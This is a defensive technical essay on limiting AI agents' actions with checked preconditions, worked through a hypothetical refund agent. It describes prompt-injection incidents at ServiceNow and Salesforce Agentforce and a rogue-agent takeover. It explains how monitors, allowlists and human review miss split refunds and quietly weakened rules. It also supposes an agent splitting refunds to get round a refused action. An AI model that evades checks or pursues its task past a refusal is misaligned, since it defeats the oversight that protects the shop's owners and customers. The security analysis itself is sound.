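The IssueRefund action requires a reason, but the type check only confirms that the reason is a string, so "arrived damaged" passes even if the agent made it up. The shop could replace the free text with a list of five permitted reasons. That would make the log easier to search, but the agent could still pick the wrong one, and the check would accept it.

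Several recent defences check where a value came from. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes AuthorityFlow, which works out the facts behind each argument of a call, including intermediate facts, and finds the passage that supports each one. Without the intermediate facts, an order number could count as supported just for appearing in the agent's input. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) lets through known values from trusted sources and sends all others to a further check.

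*MetaPermit* (2026) has a model assign each call labels from a fixed set, such as whether the user's request justifies the recipient of a payment. Ordinary rules then turn the labels into a decision, and they refuse the call if any label is missing. Hidden text therefore has to cause a combination of wrong labels to get a harmful call allowed, whereas one mistake would be enough if the model answered only "allow" or "deny".

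These defences still depend on trusted sources. *Agenra* warns that a trusted retrieval tool can return text an attacker wrote. In an experiment in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, planted text overturned one check's verdict 99% of the time, although the check accepted only tool results as evidence. A stricter version required each result to match a lookup the agent had made. This distinguished real results from planted ones in the attacks tested, but it wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the tool that returned the result.

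If the customer lies about the damage, the reason in the call is false even though it comes from the right source, his own complaint. To catch false claims, the shop has to change what the precondition tests. It could require an inspection record that only warehouse staff can create after the desk comes back. That makes sense for a $1,200 refund but probably not for a $60 one, since collecting a desk may cost more than $60. Below some amount, the shop will have to accept some false claims.

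The layer can at least measure how often an agent takes the actions it permits. If customers normally report damage to 4% of desks and the agent records damage on 12% in one month, someone should look at a sample of those orders. The check comes too late to prevent the refunds, but it can find an agent that grants refunds too readily as well as a dishonest customer.

### Permitted actions that add up

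Now suppose a customer has a $1,500 order and the agent refunds $400 on it three times. The shop's two preconditions test the total against the price and each refund against $500:

| Refund | Amount | Total refunded | Total within the $1,500 price? | Amount within $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $400 | $400 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $400 | $800 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $400 | $1,200 | Yes | Yes |

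An agent can give a customer $1,200 in three smaller refunds without a manager's approval, although a single refund of that size would need it. The approval rule catches a harmful refund only if that refund is large. An attacker could split the refund deliberately, but a well-meaning agent could also split it to finish its task after the control layer refuses the full $1,200.

The remedy is to apply the $500 test to the running total:

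```
requires  order.refunded + amount <= 500, or a manager's approval
          on record for this order and this amount
```

The first refund passes because the total is $400. The second would bring the total to $800, so it needs a manager's approval. The new rule also affects honest customers. Someone who received $450 for a broken shelf now needs the same approval for another $60 when a hinge fails.

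#### Across orders and agents

The running total covers only one order. If a customer has three orders of $500 each, the agent can refund $400 on each. No order's refunds exceed $500, and the customer again receives $1,200. A total stored on the customer would catch this at the second refund, but a customer with three accounts would have three totals.

Several agents can safely share an order's refund total if they all use IssueRefund and the software checks and updates the total in one step. But that total doesn't include compensation given through other actions. Suppose a loyalty agent can grant store credit and a delivery agent can send replacement goods, each up to $500. A customer could get a $400 refund, $400 of credit and a $400 replacement table, while order.refunded would show only $400. The shop would need one compensation total that all three actions update, and anyone adding a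 fourth way to compensate customers would have to know to include it.

A limit on the whole shop is cruder but harder to get around. With a cap of $5,000 a day on refunds without a manager's approval, the agents can issue twelve refunds of $400, and the control layer refuses the thirteenth. The cap limits the day's loss whatever the cause, even if the refunds go to many accounts that seem unrelated. But once the agents reach it, every honest customer who wants a refund that day has to wait for a manager, so an attacker can use up the cap to delay everyone else's refunds. The manager also gets a long queue of mostly legitimate requests and may start approving them by habit.

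#### Combinations that no total can catch

Some rules concern what data an action uses, so the shop can't enforce them by adding up amounts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the report's name is unremarkable. Only the report's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

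One monitor records which data went into each file. Before a file leaves, the monitor compares that history with the user's instructions and blocks the action if the history breaks a rule or is incomplete. In tests with two small language models, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 attacked runs without the monitor and 13 of 240 with it. They completed 206 of 240 ordinary tasks with the monitor, compared with 214 without it. In a separate test on violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor detected 69 of 80, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps.

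The monitor needs a complete record of the agent's work. When parts of the record were missing, it detected 51 of the 80 violations, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell to 77% because it blocked uncertain actions. An ontology that covers only some of a company's systems would leave similar gaps. *ToolGuardian* (2026) uses rules about combinations of tools, such as one that blocks unauthorised network traffic after an agent has read sensitive local data. Such rules can work with less detailed records, but someone has to anticipate each combination.

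The risk also depends on the model. Pandey and colleagues tested cumulative consent on two models. The failures described earlier all came from Qwen3-30B, while Gemma-4 never exceeded the user's overall limit, even without a guard. A company that tested only Gemma-4 would have seen no need for a cumulative limit, and could have discovered the problem only after switching models.

### Authority borrowed from a more privileged user

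A check on the current user assumes that the user wants what the agent is about to do, which isn't true when the agent is a confused deputy.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for help desks and other internal requests, and its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents pass work to one another. In 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that text in a ticket from a low-privileged user could influence agents running with an administrator's rights. By default, an agent runs with the privileges of the person who started the conversation. The system did not compare the rights of the user who wrote the ticket with the rights the agent was about to use. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the tests and did not prevent this.

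ServiceNow's default settings made the consequences worse. They put agents published to the same channel in one team and made them available to each other, so an agent that only summarised tickets could call one that edited records. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behaviour and clarified its documentation of the settings, so customers have to change them themselves.

AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, recommends that companies put agents with different duties in separate teams and have a person confirm any action by a powerful tool. Separate teams limit what a misled agent can reach, though it can still misuse the tools in its own team. Confirmation depends on the person paying attention. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Paul Fipps, ServiceNow's president of global customer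 operations, has said some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check.

An ontology that checks only the current user has the same gap, so the refund agent could pay for the undamaged chair under the support worker's login. Surapani and colleagues argue that authorisation should depend on the whole chain of people and programs behind a call, the scope of the task and how long the authority lasts.

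Limiting an agent's rights to those its task requires is more practical than limiting them to those shared by the user and everyone whose text the agent has read. The shared-rights rule would stop an agent from issuing refunds once it had opened a customer's email, because customers have no right to issue them. Under the task-based rule, a session for summarising complaints has no right to approve refunds, even when a manager starts it. If a task does require refunds, granting the right for only one order limits the damage, but a customer can still mislead the agent about that order.

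### Permitted reads and permitted outputs

The shop's agent is allowed to read customers' records and send emails. If the control layer checks these permissions separately, nothing prevents the agent from emailing one customer's address to another customer, because neither check covers whether the recipient may see the data.

The Agentforce leak known as ForcedLeak shows why the destination matters. Noma Security found in 2025 that text submitted through a public form could lead Salesforce's agents to send customer data to an outside server. The agents had access to this data for their ordinary work. Salesforce restricted the web addresses to which data could go, but nobody had checked that every domain on its list still belonged to the organisation it trusted, and one domain's registration had expired. An attacker could have bought that domain cheaply, according to Infosecurity Magazine's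 *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

Noma also blamed weak validation of the agent's context and an overly permissive model, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. Salesforce's response mainly addressed where agents could send output. According to SecurityWeek, it regained control of the domain and blocked agents from sending output to untrusted domains. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that from 8 September 2025, administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed. Checking the destination is sensible because it works even if the model follows the planted text.

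An allowlist for web addresses doesn't stop data from leaving through other channels, such as email. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* reported that researchers had again used a public form to make Agentforce disclose customer data, this time by email. Salesforce patched that flaw too. It also made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat.

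The entries on an allowlist can also be too broad. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes a product that removes web addresses from its answers until an administrator trusts them, and gives Google Docs as an example of an address to add. A company may need that entry to reach its own documents, but the domain also hosts strangers' documents, and a rule that checks only the domain allows both.

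The simplest defence for the refund agent is to let each session open only the records of the customer who wrote in, so that a reply to him can't contain anyone else's address. The session may still contain notes about him that he isn't supposed to see, which need the same precautions as his fraud score.

### Actions that do more than they declare

Suppose the shop has an action called CloseComplaint, which marks a complaint as closed. At a marketing manager's request, a developer later adds a side effect that sends the customer a $50 voucher, but nobody changes the action's name or parameters. An agent told to tidy up the queue then closes 200 old complaints and gives away $10,000 in vouchers. Every call passes the action's preconditions, because they were written when closing a complaint was harmless.

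The failed assumption here is that an action's name and parameters describe everything it does. The agent's developer may have assumed the same when deciding which actions needed a person's approval. The shop's refund limits also don't apply to the voucher, because it doesn't change order.refunded.

In Palantir's Ontology, anyone who can set up an action can configure its side effects, though connecting a webhook to an outside system requires additional permissions. Palantir also notes that users can create objects they can't view if the object type accepts edits only through actions. An agent running under a user's login may therefore be unable to inspect what it has just created.

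The shop can require builders to declare an action's effects and then compare the declaration with what the action does. *ToolGuardian* includes a similar comparison in its run-time checks. The shop can also give the code behind each action its own narrow login, so that a function for closing complaints has no access to the voucher system. The developer would then have to ask for that access, which would give someone a chance to question the change.

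Neither measure covers what happens after a request leaves the ontology. The shop's log may show that CloseComplaint sent one message to the marketing system, but not that the marketing system then issued a voucher and added the customer to a mailing list. Testing can also miss effects that occur only in unusual cases, such as a complaint about an order from another country. For important actions, the shop should check the results in the connected systems as well as review the action's code.

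### Changes to the schema

Preconditions protect the shop only while their definitions stay the same, and companies now use agents to help write those definitions. On Palantir's platform, a person must approve any change an agent proposes to the main ontology through Palantir MCP. Palantir also disables local use of the MCP server until a customer turns it on. These controls depend on the reviewer recognising a harmful change.

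Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to reduce the number of refunds that fail. The agent might propose any of these changes:

| Proposed change | What it permits | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit in IssueRefund from $500 to $5,000 | Large refunds without a manager | A different number in the approval rule |
| Add a GrantCredit action with no preconditions | Unlimited store credit | A useful new action; the missing limit is easy to overlook |
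| Count only completed payments in order.refunded | Several refunds while earlier ones are pending | What looks like an accounting correction |

Most reviewers would question the $5,000 limit. The change to order.refunded is harder to judge because it seems reasonable to leave out payments that haven't completed and may fail. But if payments take two days, an agent can issue three $400 refunds on the $1,500 order in one afternoon, and the total will be zero each time the control layer checks it. The new test on the running total would permit all three, and also a fourth, which would take the refunds to $1,600, more than the order's price. Nobody has edited IssueRefund, so a person who reviews only the change to Order may never look at the rules that change weakens.

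The agent might propose this change without a hostile goal, because it found that the total included failed payments and chose the simplest correction. A manipulated agent could propose the same change with the same explanation.

#### Whether human review is enough

Hossain and colleagues tested how well people review an agent's requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, divided them among four interfaces and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. These are the results:

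| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

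Giving reviewers more information helped a great deal, but they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests under the best design. The benefit of spelling out the consequence is less certain, because each group had only 20 people and the difference from the full log could be due to chance. With either interface, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps. The change to order.refunded is of this kind, because its effect depends on a precondition elsewhere in the ontology.

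The participants were volunteers judging an agent's actions, so the percentages don't carry over to professionals reviewing a schema. A developer who knows the shop's systems would probably do better, and proposals arrive less often than permission prompts, as Claude Code's plans do. But half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would keep anyone alert. A reviewer who sees one dangerous proposal in several hundred has more reason to expect the next one to be safe.

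Human review is therefore useful but not enough for rules that control money or access. The shop can give the reviewer better evidence by replaying past calls against the proposed version, with the original payment timing, and listing every call that the old version refused and the new one would permit. For the change to order.refunded, the list would show any second refund that the old version had stopped while the first was still pending. The replay needs a record of refused calls, which Palantir's action log doesn't keep. It also can't reveal a type of misuse nobody has tried yet, so the shop should add invented cases, including the three $400 refunds.

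The shop can also restrict who proposes which changes. *Agenra* doesn't let the agent under its control change the policy or issue approvals. The shop could apply that rule to its refund agent, let a separate coding agent propose changes, and have someone other than the developer who assigned the task review them. It could require a second reviewer, who is responsible for refunds, for changes to preconditions or to any property that a precondition reads. Both reviewers may still miss the same subtle error, particularly if they rely on the coding agent's summary of its proposal.

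Ontology review also misses changes to the agents. In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers had used a single edit permission on Google's AI platform to create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. An attacker who controlled the shop's refund agent this way could use its permitted actions without proposing a schema change. The shop should grant permission to edit an agent as carefully as permission to issue refunds.
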